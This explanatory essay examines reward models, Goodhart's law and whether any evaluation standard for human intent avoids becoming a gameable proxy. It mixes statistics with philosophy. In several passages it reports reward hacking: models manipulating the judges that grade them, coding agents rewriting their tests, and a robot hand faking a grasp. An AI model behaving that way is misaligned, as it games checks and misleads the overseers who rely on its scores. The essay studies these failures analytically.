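# Can any gold standard for human intent avoid becoming another gameable proxy?

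## Reward models, the standards they are judged by, and Goodhart's law

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a number, how highly people would rate the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other AI systems because people need time to check for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and training requires far more judgments than people can supply. The number is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for intent, which nobody can measure directly. Intent here means what the people responsible for a system want from it, as distinct from any record or measurement of those wants.

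Reward models make mistakes, so developers check them against a standard, such as human labels, test results or outputs from other models. A gold standard is one that evaluators treat as the truth. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to track its goal less well once people use it as a target, a problem that worried economists and social scientists well before anyone trained a reward model. The regress argument is that the gold standard is also only a proxy, so the same worry applies to it.

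### Training and using a reward model

Training starts from comparisons. A rater reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and the developer collects thousands of such choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual way of turning the choices into scores. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

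$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the model until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices raters made. Only differences between scores count, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

Developers can then use the finished reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective as the average reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the language model before this training. KL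 divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of outputs is from the reference model's. It is zero when both models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favors outputs the reference model would rarely produce.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The system draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, which built a question-answering model that browses the web, keeping the best of 64 responses beat the reinforcement learning model, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. But this takes enough computing to generate 64 responses each time a user wants one. Best-of-n also applies rather little optimization. Its KL divergence from the original model is about log n − (n−1)/n nats, or 3.2 nats for 64 samples. Reaching 10 nats takes an n of around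 60,000.

### What developers compare a reward model with

The most familiar standard is a set of crowd labels, which are comparisons by ordinary raters that the developer holds back from training. They stand in for what users, or the developer, would prefer after careful thought. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels as ground truth. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, two reasonable people may disagree, and a rater may favor a response because it is longer or sounds confident.

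Expert verdicts serve as a proxy for correct judgment when ordinary raters cannot tell a good answer from a merely plausible one. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, reports that automatic evaluators already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the highest-quality annotation can improve them further. But experts willing to judge long texts are notoriously hard to hire.

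Developers can also use measured outcomes instead of human raters. A program runs unit tests on code, or checks the final answer to a math problem against a key, and the result serves as a proxy for doing the task properly. This proxy can miss a lot. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same score. Another option is to have a stronger AI model judge the work. Its verdict is a proxy for a human verdict, which is itself a proxy for intent, and the judge's biases pass into whatever developers build on it.

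A single benchmark may mix several of these. The RewardBench 2 score is an average over six domains, and Malik and colleagues determined the right answers differently in each. Two AI judges had to agree before a response counted as factually accurate. Small programs checked whether responses followed instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and the researchers verified every math item by hand.

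A reward model can also be judged by using it and measuring how good the resulting model is. This test is the closest to what a reward model is for, but it takes a lot of compute, and the resulting model is again scored on other benchmarks, which are a proxy for usefulness in practice. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, and found that the RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks (1 would be a perfect linear relation). When they used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, the score roughly identified the poor ones but hardly separated the decent from the good. Some top-scoring reward models trained the language model badly, apparently because they were derived from a different base model than the language model was.

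*R-Align* (2026) found an even weaker link. On one set of comparisons, reward models' agreement with labels had a correlation of only 0.366 with the quality of the trained model, while a score that also accounted for their written reasoning had a correlation of 0.947. The label accuracies were all between about 73 and 76 percent, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation. But a developer choosing between two good reward models is usually comparing accuracies that close.

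### Training on a standard and choosing by it

Selection pressure is how strongly developers choose or train models, checkpoints (saved stages of training) or outputs for their score on a standard. Developers can apply it by training on the standard directly, using the labels as training data or rewarding the model for passing the unit tests. They can also keep the standard out of training and use it only to choose which reward model to keep, which checkpoint to stop at or which design to develop further.

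Even if no model trains on a standard, choosing the model that scores best on it can produce an inflated score. Suppose a lab trains 20 reward models, each of which would agree with raters exactly 70 percent of the time in the long run, and tests them all on the same 500 held-back comparisons. With 500 comparisons, luck alone moves a score by about two percentage points in either direction, so the highest of the 20 scores will typically be close to 74 percent. If the lab keeps that model and reports 74 percent, the model will still score only about 70 percent on fresh comparisons.

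Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe how researchers commonly use a holdout set, which is data kept out of training for testing. Researchers try many predictors on it and report the best, tune settings with it, and use it to decide when to stop training. According to Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, the problem starts when a team changes its model in response to a score, because the model then depends on the holdout data. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint over a variety of settings for their own reinforcement learning runs. They suspect that the first RewardBench suffered "metric capture", since scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own. This is weak evidence, because other developers' models may differ from one another in more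 ways.

Using a test to choose between models seems to put less pressure on the test than training against it, though people dispute how much less. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a case where one training idea in ten yields an aligned model, roughly one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones, and any misaligned model is a tiny change away from passing. If developers train against the test, the models that would have failed it probably learn to pass and stay misaligned, so a model that passes still has only a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If they use the test only at the end and discard every failure, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 pass, so a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. The post compares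 this with looking for a French speaker. Asking passersby to translate a phrase works well enough, but a poster that announces the phrase and a prize attracts people who have looked up the translation.

The post concedes that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than drawing ideas at random, and can overfit that way. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to the post's general lesson. The odds that a passing model is aligned depend both on how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones and on how common aligned models were before testing. Training on the test may make it worse at separating them and still raise the share of aligned models. If that share rose from 10 to 60 percent, developers would be better off even if the test had become useless. This is a fair point about producing good models, but on either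 account the standard becomes a worse measure once developers train on it.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. For example, a central bank might notice that some measure of the money supply moves with inflation, then find that the relation disappears once it uses that measure to guide policy. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, claimed more broadly that the more social indicators such as school test scores count in decisions, the more people corrupt them, and the more the indicators distort the processes they were supposed to monitor. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern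 in 1997.

Goodhart's law describes a measure that stops being informative. Campbell's law also covers damage to the thing being measured, as when teachers narrow their lessons to test preparation. Both problems can occur with reward models, because scores can inflate and the responses can get worse.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms covered by Goodhart's law, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies all four to reward models.

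Regressional failure occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Keeping the highest-scoring response then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors in the scoring. Gao and colleagues calculate the discount. Let quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$ both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and let the score be their sum. The expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

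$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. The effect is mild in this simple form, because expected quality still rises with the score, just more slowly.

Extremal failure is more serious. Selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. This makes overoptimization possible, in which real quality stalls or falls while the score rises. For example, the longer answer may always have been the better one in the reward model's training data. Reinforcement learning then produces answers much longer than any in those data, and the scores keep climbing although the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models write very long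 answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Length can mislead at ordinary values too. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and they are good because they are informative. Length then predicts quality in the raters' choices but doesn't cause it, so a language model that pads its answers raises its score without improving them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal failure, which happens when someone intervenes on a feature that only correlates with the goal.

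Adversarial failure happens when another agent with different goals acts on the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to cause it. By 2026, Wang and colleagues could list models manipulating the reward model or judge that grades them, and coding agents rewriting the tests they are supposed to pass. It is debatable whether such systems have goals in the sense Manheim and Garrabrant meant, but the measure fails in much the same way even if they don't.

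### Test-set overfitting and the validity gap

The lab with 20 reward models went wrong because it had only 500 comparisons. This is test-set overfitting, which means doing well on the particular items in a test but not on fresh items of the same kind. Gao and colleagues note that one can see overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. The lab can use statistical remedies, such as collecting new comparisons or querying the old ones through an algorithm like the one Dwork and colleagues designed, which reveals so little about them that the lab can reuse them many times.

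Suppose the lab now has unlimited comparisons, but in one pair out of ten the raters pick the longer response although the developers want the shorter one. Reward model A always gives the higher score to the response that matches intent, so it agrees with the raters 90 percent of the time. Reward model B has learned the raters' bias toward length and agrees with them 100 percent of the time. The lab chooses B, and a million fresh comparisons from the same raters would support the same choice. This is a validity gap, the difference between intent and what a standard measures even with unlimited data. Gao and colleagues studied the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, and say that their set-up cannot capture the mismatch between labels and intent. As an example of the second mismatch, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually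 grasping it.

Psychologists have an older term, construct validity, for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to tests of things like personality, which nobody can verify directly. A benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out part of its target, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes. In an experiment by Gehrmann, two AI judges decided whether summaries were attributable to their source articles. They agreed with each other 89 percent of the time but matched the human labels only 74 and 70 percent of the time. The judges may have shared a blind spot, but the human raters agreed among themselves only 73 percent of the time, so it is unclear from these figures who was right.

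Much of the reassuring evidence about benchmarks concerns only test-set overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. Reuse of the old test was therefore unlikely to have caused the drop. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions with final rankings on data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. These results may not hold for language models. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* points out that language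 models train on huge crawls of the internet, so nobody can control how much that training has already prepared a model for a given test.

Even at their most favorable, these results do not narrow the validity gap. The new ImageNet sets closely followed the original procedure, so any fault in that procedure would affect both. A larger sample would not reveal the gap either. The usual check is whether a new test agrees with existing tests of the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, notes that researchers have validated few, if any, of the existing tests, so the comparison may be with something equally invalid. The study compared whole groups of benchmarks instead. Among safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same concept, model rankings often correlated only weakly.

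## The argument that every standard is only another proxy

A lab that suspects a validity gap in its labels can look for it by comparing them with a better measure. The regress argument starts from the observation that this measure is also a standard. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a paper on AI systems that satisfy their objectives in unintended ways, raises the question of who will guard the guards, since defenses against gaming have objectives of their own, which models may also game.

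In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can measure intent directly, so developers judge a reward model by comparing it with a standard.
2. Every standard is a record or measurement of something other than intent, so it may be wrong about intent.
3. Every standard tracks intent less well once developers select against it.
4. Developers can find out how wrong a standard is only by comparing it with another standard, and when they act on the comparison they select against the new standard too.

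Therefore no standard is final. Every check needs a further check, which is open to the same doubt and starts to get worse as soon as developers rely on it.

Suppose a company is building an assistant that answers patients' questions about their symptoms. It checks its reward model against crowd labels and adjusts the model until the two agree more often. The raters like confident, reassuring answers, so the adjusted model gives higher scores to those answers. The company notices and pays physicians to label answers instead. Physicians catch many confident errors, but they spend a few minutes on each answer and never meet the patient. Reward models adjusted to match the physicians' labels end up scoring clinical wording higher, and some patients misread that wording.

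The company now counts how many patients receive emergency care within a month. A low count may mean that the advice was good, or that the assistant talked people out of going to hospital, and training on the count would reward both. So the company buys a stronger AI judge, which reads each conversation together with the patient's later records. The usual way to check the judge's verdicts before trusting them is to compare them with physicians' verdicts, which the company has already found inadequate.

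Nothing in the argument denies that the company made progress. The physicians did catch errors that the crowd had missed.

### Being wrong and getting worse

Premise 2, fallibility, is the claim about knowledge that any standard may be wrong. Premise 3, decay, is the causal claim that selection makes any standard worse. Fallibility does not imply decay, though people often confuse the two. A luggage scale that reads two kilos too heavy is wrong every time, but someone who uses it to find the lightest of ten suitcases, or of ten thousand, will still find it. Random error is more harmful than this constant error, but in Gao and colleagues' formula for a noisy score, expected quality keeps rising with the score.

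Even an error that grows under selection may do no damage. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a factory owner who wants nails and counts straight pieces of metal. A powerful AI system that maximizes the count takes over more and more of the world's metal, and nail production collapses. Armstrong then considers an odd goal, twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. If the system ends up with 1,000 pieces and no nails, the count is 1,000 too high for an owner who wants nails, who gets none, and 1,000 too low for an owner with the odd goal, who scores 2,000. The errors are the same size, but maximizing the count harms only the owner who wanted nails. Armstrong's point is that people who invoke Goodhart's law assume their real goals are like wanting nails, which is usually reasonable but is an extra assumption.

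A comment on Armstrong's post shows how the harm can arise without any hostile or cunning system. Let a person's well-being be $x + 2y$. Because $y$ has always been 10, the person has never noticed that it matters and tries to maximize $x$ alone. But $x$ and $y$ draw on a shared pool of resources, so $x + y$ cannot exceed 20. At $x = 2$ well-being is 22, and it climbs to 30 as $x$ reaches 10 and the pool runs out. Each further unit of $x$ takes away a unit of $y$, and at $x = 20$ well-being has fallen to 20, below where it began. If $y$ had been worth less than $x$, raising $x$ would have helped all the way. The commenter adds that a person who knows about Goodhart's law still doesn't know when to stop. Knowing that requires access to well-being itself, or a better proxy for it, which is premise 4 again.

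Decay also depends on whether models can exploit the errors in a standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents graded by AI judges, argues that under enough optimization pressure, a system tends to satisfy the reward signal instead of the true objective if the signal is learnable and easier to satisfy. The paper therefore recommends that deterministic checks, meaning fixed programs, control which changes an agent may keep, on the grounds that an agent can neither learn nor persuade them. This seems too hopeful about programs, since coding agents have rewritten the tests they had to pass. But the two conditions look right, and they allow for a fallible standard that does not decay because its errors are too obscure or too difficult for present models to exploit. A standard that does decay must be fallible, because selection cannot separate a standard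 from intent if the two agree everywhere.

Some conclusions need only one of the claims. Fallibility alone shows that the medical company should never be certain its reward model matches intent, even if it trained nothing. Decay in one benchmark is enough to show that last year's scores on it meant more than this year's. But the conclusion that further checking can never catch up with further optimization requires both claims to hold for every standard. A fallible standard that did not decay would stay as good as it was on the day the company adopted it, and the company could move to a lasting standard if only some of them decayed.

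Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, combine the two claims to argue for a limit on how far anyone optimizes general-purpose AI. They hold that developers cannot fully translate their intent into a formal objective, and that training never satisfies even the stated objective exactly. Strong optimization can turn these gaps into failure, and nobody can tell beforehand at what point. The argument is weakest in moving from gap to failure. Maier and colleagues say that nobody can distinguish a gap from those that lead to collapse without describing it mathematically. That is a good reason for caution with powerful systems, but a much weaker reason to predict that any particular gap will lead to collapse.

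### Goodhart's Curse and the move to a meta-level

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, uses the name Goodhart's Curse for a combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse, an effect known from decision analysis. Suppose someone chooses among ten actions by their estimated value. Five are worth \$10 each, and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of \$2. The other five lose \$20 each and are harder to assess, so their errors have a standard deviation of \$100. None of the estimates is biased, yet the highest will belong to a losing action about nine times in ten, because at least one of the five noisier estimates usually exceeds about \$12, the typical highest estimate among the good actions. The error in the highest estimate tends to grow with the number of options.

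Yudkowsky applies this to an AI system that has learned an estimate of human values. Even if the estimate underrates outcomes as often as it overrates them, a system that searches for the outcomes with the highest estimated value will disproportionately select overrated ones, and a more powerful system searches through more outcomes.

One remedy is to have the system treat its estimate as uncertain, keep learning, and avoid outcomes it is unsure about. Yudkowsky replies that the designers still have to define what the system is estimating, and they can get this definition wrong. Suppose they define it as whatever human brains most want. While the system knows little about brains, it treats a person shouting "stop" as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain in detail and becomes certain that what human brains most want is heroin, so the shouting gives it no new information. Learning has removed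 the errors in its estimate of what brains most want, but not the designers' error in defining the target that way.

The same reasoning applies to rules for caution. If designers tell the system to choose only conservative options or to optimize only mildly, they must define "conservative" or "mildly", and a strong search may find cases where the definition fails. The medical company would face a smaller version of this problem if it replaced physicians' labels with a prediction of what physicians would say after a week of reflection. It would have to decide which physicians to include and what they could read during the week.

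Yudkowsky's argument is convincing about fallibility, because there is always a definition somewhere that people can get wrong. It is less complete about decay, since Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse. Later theorems on proxies partly fill that gap. For example, if estimates and true values follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, choosing the highest estimate remains the best strategy and will probably turn out very well. The argument also doesn't show that errors stay the same size from one level to the next. A definition of reflective judgment could go wrong in far fewer cases than the quick labels it replaces.

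### What a complete record of behavior leaves open

Goodhart's Curse requires a powerful search, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a difficulty that would remain with no search at all. His "easy goal inference problem" assumes a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and a lookup table of everything a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

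Suppose the table shows that a rater would nearly always choose the longer of two answers. The rater may value detail, or may mistake length for care and would want developers to ignore these choices. The entries in the table are the same in both cases. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) lists several things that one choice between two responses might express: an ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence how the AI behaves later.

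The ambiguity doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to imitate the rater, since a more accurate model of the rater is then a better one. But developers often want systems that do better than the people who supplied the data, and for that they need a model of human mistakes to determine which parts of a person's behavior to keep and which to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" and points out that accuracy can't help developers choose it. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding, and both explanations predict the same moves. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is general. As *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) summarizes their result, one cannot deduce the preferences of irrational agents from behavior alone.

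The table also records what the rater would say after someone had explained the mistake and given them a month to think. That answer is probably better evidence than the quick choice, but the table also records what the rater would say after a month with a skilled manipulator. Somebody has to decide which entries count as reflection and which as manipulation, and that decision is part of the error model. A commenter on Christiano's post suggests instead protecting a person's agency whenever their preference is unclear, even if this satisfies their preferences less well. That may be wise, but the developer would then need a standard for agency.

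Christiano accepts that simple error models have worked in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they will work for tasks like designing a city or running a company. So the problem is serious for a reward model that grades strategic advice but minor for one that grades how neatly a program lays out a table. Where the problem applies, it supports a strong form of fallibility, since more data of the same kind would not help. It does not support decay, because nobody in the thought experiment selects anything.

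### When a regress is vicious

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces a similar regress to the ancient Greek skeptic Sextus Empiricus. It begins with two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? We seem to need an answer to each before we can answer the other. For reward models, the questions become which responses match intent and which standard identifies them.

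The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought there were only three responses. A particularist starts from cases. The medical company knows that an answer recommending bleach for a sore throat is bad, so it rejects any standard the answer would meet. A methodist starts from a criterion, such as the majority verdict of five physicians, and accepts whatever follows. A skeptic holds that nobody can start from either. Chisholm believed that all three, including the skeptic, assume what they need to prove. He preferred particularism because it at least allows progress. Coherentists would have the company revise its verdicts on cases and its criteria against each other until they fit, but critics reply that this too assumes a starting point.

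A developer might demand proof that a source is reliable before accepting anything from it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, this demand leads to the problem of the criterion, but dropping it makes knowledge look too easy. Without it, the developer could go through 500 labels, infer each time that the answer the label favors is better, and conclude that the labels were right 500 times out of 500.

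The German philosopher Hans Albert argued in 1968 that trying to justify a belief with certainty must go on forever, run in a circle, or stop at an arbitrary point. He called this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The medical company can likewise keep buying stronger judges, check its judge against the physicians whom the judge was meant to improve on, or declare the physicians' labels a gold standard. Albert advised giving up on certainty, so that people may stop wherever they like, provided they are willing to reopen the question.

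Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, found a regress in the dispute over whether Joseph Weber had detected gravitational radiation. To know whether a detector worked, scientists had to know whether it gave the right result. But the right result depended on whether there was any radiation to detect, and only a working detector could settle that. Collins concluded that scientists end such disputes by social negotiation, which many would think underrates evidence. He also placed the regress at the research frontier, since in familiar work a successful result shows that the experiment was done properly. A similar distinction applies to reward models. If physicians and an AI judge disagree about a sprained ankle, other evidence will soon show who is right, but if they disagree about a case that no physician understands well, the disagreement alone does not show whether the judge has made a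 mistake or seen something the physicians missed. A developer can plant known errors in answers and see whether the judge finds them, much as a physicist can feed a detector an artificial signal, but this tests only for errors that somebody thought of planting.

An endless series is not a fault in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that every natural number has a successor, which few people find troubling. A regress is vicious if it defeats the purpose of the theory that produces it. In the encyclopedia's example, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Each loan explains how one person got the sugar. But Anne has gained a bag without anyone losing one, and the chain never explains where the sugar came from. The philosopher Ricki Bliss discusses chains of things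 that depend on one another for their existence, and argues that whether such a regress is vicious depends on which of these two kinds of explanation one was looking for.

A standard can provide evidence without borrowing its authority from another standard. If all authority were borrowed, the regress argument would succeed. Crowd labels would count only because physicians endorsed them, physicians' labels would count only because outcomes bore them out, and an endless chain would leave every standard with no authority. But Peter Klein, who defends infinite chains of reasons, holds that one proposition can be a reason for another simply by making it more probable. The reason must itself have a further reason behind it, but that isn't what makes it a reason. Likewise, physicians' labels can be evidence about an answer because physicians know medicine, whether or not anybody has checked the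 physicians. A later check may raise or lower the company's confidence in them, but their labels already had some value as evidence.

On this view, fallibility alone produces an endless regress, which is vicious only for someone who wants a guarantee. Decay makes the problem worse because relying on a standard damages it, and how much worse depends on the sizes of the errors. Suppose that, after all the company's selection, crowd labels and physicians disagree on 10 percent of comparisons, physicians and outcomes on 1 percent, outcomes and the next standard on 0.1 percent, and so on. Crowd labels then disagree with any later standard on at most about 11 percent of comparisons, however long the chain. If the disagreement were 10 percent at every step, the bound would reach 100 percent after ten steps and guarantee nothing. Even if the disagreements shrink, the chain is informative about intent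 only if the standards approach intent, and an error they all share would prevent that. Whether real standards behave like this is an empirical question that the philosophical arguments cannot settle.

### Whether there are true values for a proxy to miss

The argument so far has treated intent as something definite that a standard can match or miss. Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, set out to describe AI designs that would escape Goodhart's law and came to think that the project made no sense in those terms. The usual form of the law, which Steiner calls "Absolute Goodhart", compares the values an AI system acts on with a person's true values. Steiner objects that people have no such values inside them to be read off. A person is a physical system, and anyone who infers values from it has to decide which parts of the system count as the person, what to do when the person says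 different things at different times, and how to extend the person's preferences to new situations. Two observers could agree on every fact about a reluctant addict and still disagree about whether the addict wants heroin, because they interpret the evidence differently.

Steiner proposes a "Relative Goodhart" instead. In this version of the law, pushing the world hard toward what is best under one interpretation of human values often gives results that are bad under others. An AI system should therefore be sensitive to a broad range of human values, learn how people want it to interpret them, and be careful about pushing the world into unfamiliar states.

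Several later papers also question the assumption of a fixed target. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that most alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, assume a single objective whose authority does not change over time. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that evaluation can change the target. Once a field accepts benchmark performance as evidence of a capability, its idea of the capability shifts toward what the benchmark can detect. After a few years with the medical assistant, physicians and patients might come to think that good advice is whatever sounds like the assistant. Its high scores would then be correct by the new definition, and Goodhart's law, which assumes a stable target, would not describe what had gone wrong. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty and equality have no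 common measure, so there are no correct weights for a reward model to learn. Spizzirri does not conclude that specifying values is hopeless, but sees a problem when a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs.

A commenter on Steiner's first post replied that Goodhart's law doesn't depend on the existence of true values. The commenter treats the law as an impossibility result, and a proof of impossibility should concede as much as it can to the other side, including that true values exist. Even then, the commenter argued, optimizing for a proxy would be dangerous, and without true values the difficulty becomes worse, or at least different. The commenter also objected that Steiner's examples show only that values are hard to infer, which is compatible with their existence. Steiner answered that the target was the naive picture in which people have a utility function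 and an AI system can be graded against it. For Steiner, the open problem is how to talk about misalignment formally without such a unique standard.

The reply is right that a developer cannot dismiss the regress by announcing that there are no true values to miss, because the developer still has to choose between standards that disagree. But the step from the easy case to the hard one is doubtful. While true values give the developer a right answer to aim for, they also make the task harder by allowing only one. If several readings of a patient's wishes are acceptable, an answer that does fairly well on all of them is good enough, and nobody has to find out which reading is correct. "Impossibility result" is also a strong name for a tendency that fails in cases as simple as the joint normal distribution.

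Relative Goodhart is useful in practice because developers can observe it by training a model on one interpretation of what people want and scoring it on others. But almost any outcome is bad on some interpretation of human values, so the restated law has almost no content until someone decides which interpretations are reasonable. Steiner would settle this by asking how people want others to interpret them. An AI system has to learn those preferences from what people say and do too, which brings back Christiano's problem.

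Many failures, such as the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, are failures under any reasonable interpretation of what the trainers wanted. Steiner's objection matters more when a standard assigns a score to a contested judgment, such as how blunt an assistant should be with a frightened patient. Physicians, patients and the company might still disagree about that even if they all knew every relevant fact.

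## What the mathematics proves about selecting on a proxy

In a simple enough model, we can calculate exactly how much selection damages a standard. Suppose the medical company's assistant drafts 100 answers to every question. Let G, the goal, be how well an answer matches intent. The crowd gives each answer a score M, which is G plus an error, and physicians give it a score H, which is G plus an error of their own. G and the two errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The company keeps the answer with the highest M.

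The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. M has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and the highest M averages 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of M, so on average half of that score is quality, and G averages 1.77. The physicians' scores played no part in the choice, so their errors still average zero over many questions and H also averages 1.77, matching G. The company can compare M with H and see that the crowd's labels now overstate quality by a factor of two.

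The company then uses the physicians' scores for selection too, keeping the answer with the highest average of M and H. The two errors partly cancel, so G rises to 2.05 and patients get better answers. But M and H both average 3.07 for the chosen answers. Because the physicians' scores were used for selection, they now overstate G as well, and the company has no unbiased score left to check the answers.

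| How the company chooses | G | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest M, independent errors | 1.77 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Highest average of M and H, independent errors | 2.05 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Highest M, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.77 | 3.55 | 2.66 |
| Highest average of M and H, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.90 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Holding H back works only if its errors are independent of M's. If physicians partly share the crowd's preference for confident answers, and the errors correlate at 0.5, selecting on M also selects for errors in H. The physicians' scores then average 2.66 when the true average is 1.77, even though nobody selected on them.

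The company might try to calculate the overstatement from answers it has not selected. If the errors are independent, the covariance of M and H equals the variance of G, so the company finds that quality makes up half the variance of M and knows to halve the highest score. If the errors are correlated at 0.5, the covariance is 1.5, and the company would conclude that quality makes up three-quarters of the variance. It would then predict a G of 2.66, which is also the score H gives that answer, so the two checks would agree even though both were wrong.

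*Photons = Tokens* (2026), which compares Goodhart's law with measurement in physics, arrives at the same discount as Gao and colleagues' formula. It writes the discount as the squared correlation between the score and the goal, which is one half in the example. With 10,000 drafts instead of 100, the draft with the highest M would average 5.45 on M and 2.72 on G. As the company drafts more answers, both the overstatement and the quality of the selected answer grow without limit.

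### Proxies for which a higher score never means a worse result

A developer might want more than an improvement on average. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can guarantee that raising the score never makes things worse. They compare policies, which are rules for how an AI system acts in each situation, possibly with some randomness. A proxy and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

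$$J_M(\pi) < J_M(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_G(\pi) > J_G(\pi')$$

Here $J_M$ and $J_G$ are the expected totals of the proxy reward and the true reward. Ties don't count, so $J_M$ may be equal where $J_G$ differs, as long as the two never give opposite orderings.

Their main theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that includes a region where every action's probability can shift slightly. On such a set, an unhackable pair of rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one reward gives them all the same value. Expected reward is the sum, over states and actions, of each action's reward multiplied by how often the policy takes it, so it is linear in those frequencies. If two linear functions don't increase in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other, which makes the pair hackable. Looking only at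 policies that already score well on the proxy does not help, because they also include such a region.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for the attic and bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, there are eight possible policies, and this proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. The two-room proxy can also misrank policies if the robot decides at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward.

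Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward, and any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither indifferent between all the policies nor equivalent to the true reward. If a lab is picking one of five finished models, its standard has to get only ten pairs right, and it can be wrong about every model the lab never built. But the theorem gives the lab no way to tell whether its crowd labels are such a proxy.

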